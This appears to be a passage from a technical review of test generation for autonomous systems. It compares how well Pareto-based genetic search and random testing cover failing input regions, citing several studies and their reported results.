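They argue on theoretical grounds that Pareto search has the wrong target for this purpose. It looks for the best trade-offs between the goals, which form a curve when there are two goals, whereas the failures fill an area. A collision at low speed is still a failure, but the search discards it if it has found a closer and faster one, even when the two have different causes. This argument is about where the search ends up. The search also finds failures on the way there, so the experiments are needed to show how much this matters.

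They tried three definitions of failure for each system, from loose to strict. Random testing covered the failing regions better than the genetic search NSGA-II in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. Adding a distance goal and repopulation together narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but the modified search still didn't outperform random testing, and neither did a different Pareto method modelled on swarms.

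Other studies have had mixed results. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati cite one in which random search generated more varied tests for a lane-keeping system than NSGA-II did, and another in which a genetic algorithm found more varied failures than random search. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of generating text inputs that vary in length and number of digits. Methods based on repeated random sampling covered about as many combinations of the two as hill climbing did, but hill climbing was better at reaching extreme cases that random sampling rarely produces, such as fairly short texts made almost entirely of digits.

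Pareto search does well when the tester wants to find the trade-offs themselves. *TESTNAV* (2026) combines disturbances of varying severity and looks for combinations that damage a system's performance most while changing its input least. On a problem with many trade-offs, its Pareto search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it found them, compared with 0.510 for random search. A greedy search that restarted whenever it got stuck scored 0.557, 9% better than random. The greedy search combined both goals into one number, so its restarts may have kept leading to the same few trade-offs.

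Random sampling can cover the failing regions evenly only if it finds enough failures. A grid could map these regions because the systems had few inputs and failed often enough. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 900 random tests find about one failure on average, which is too few to represent ten kinds of failure.
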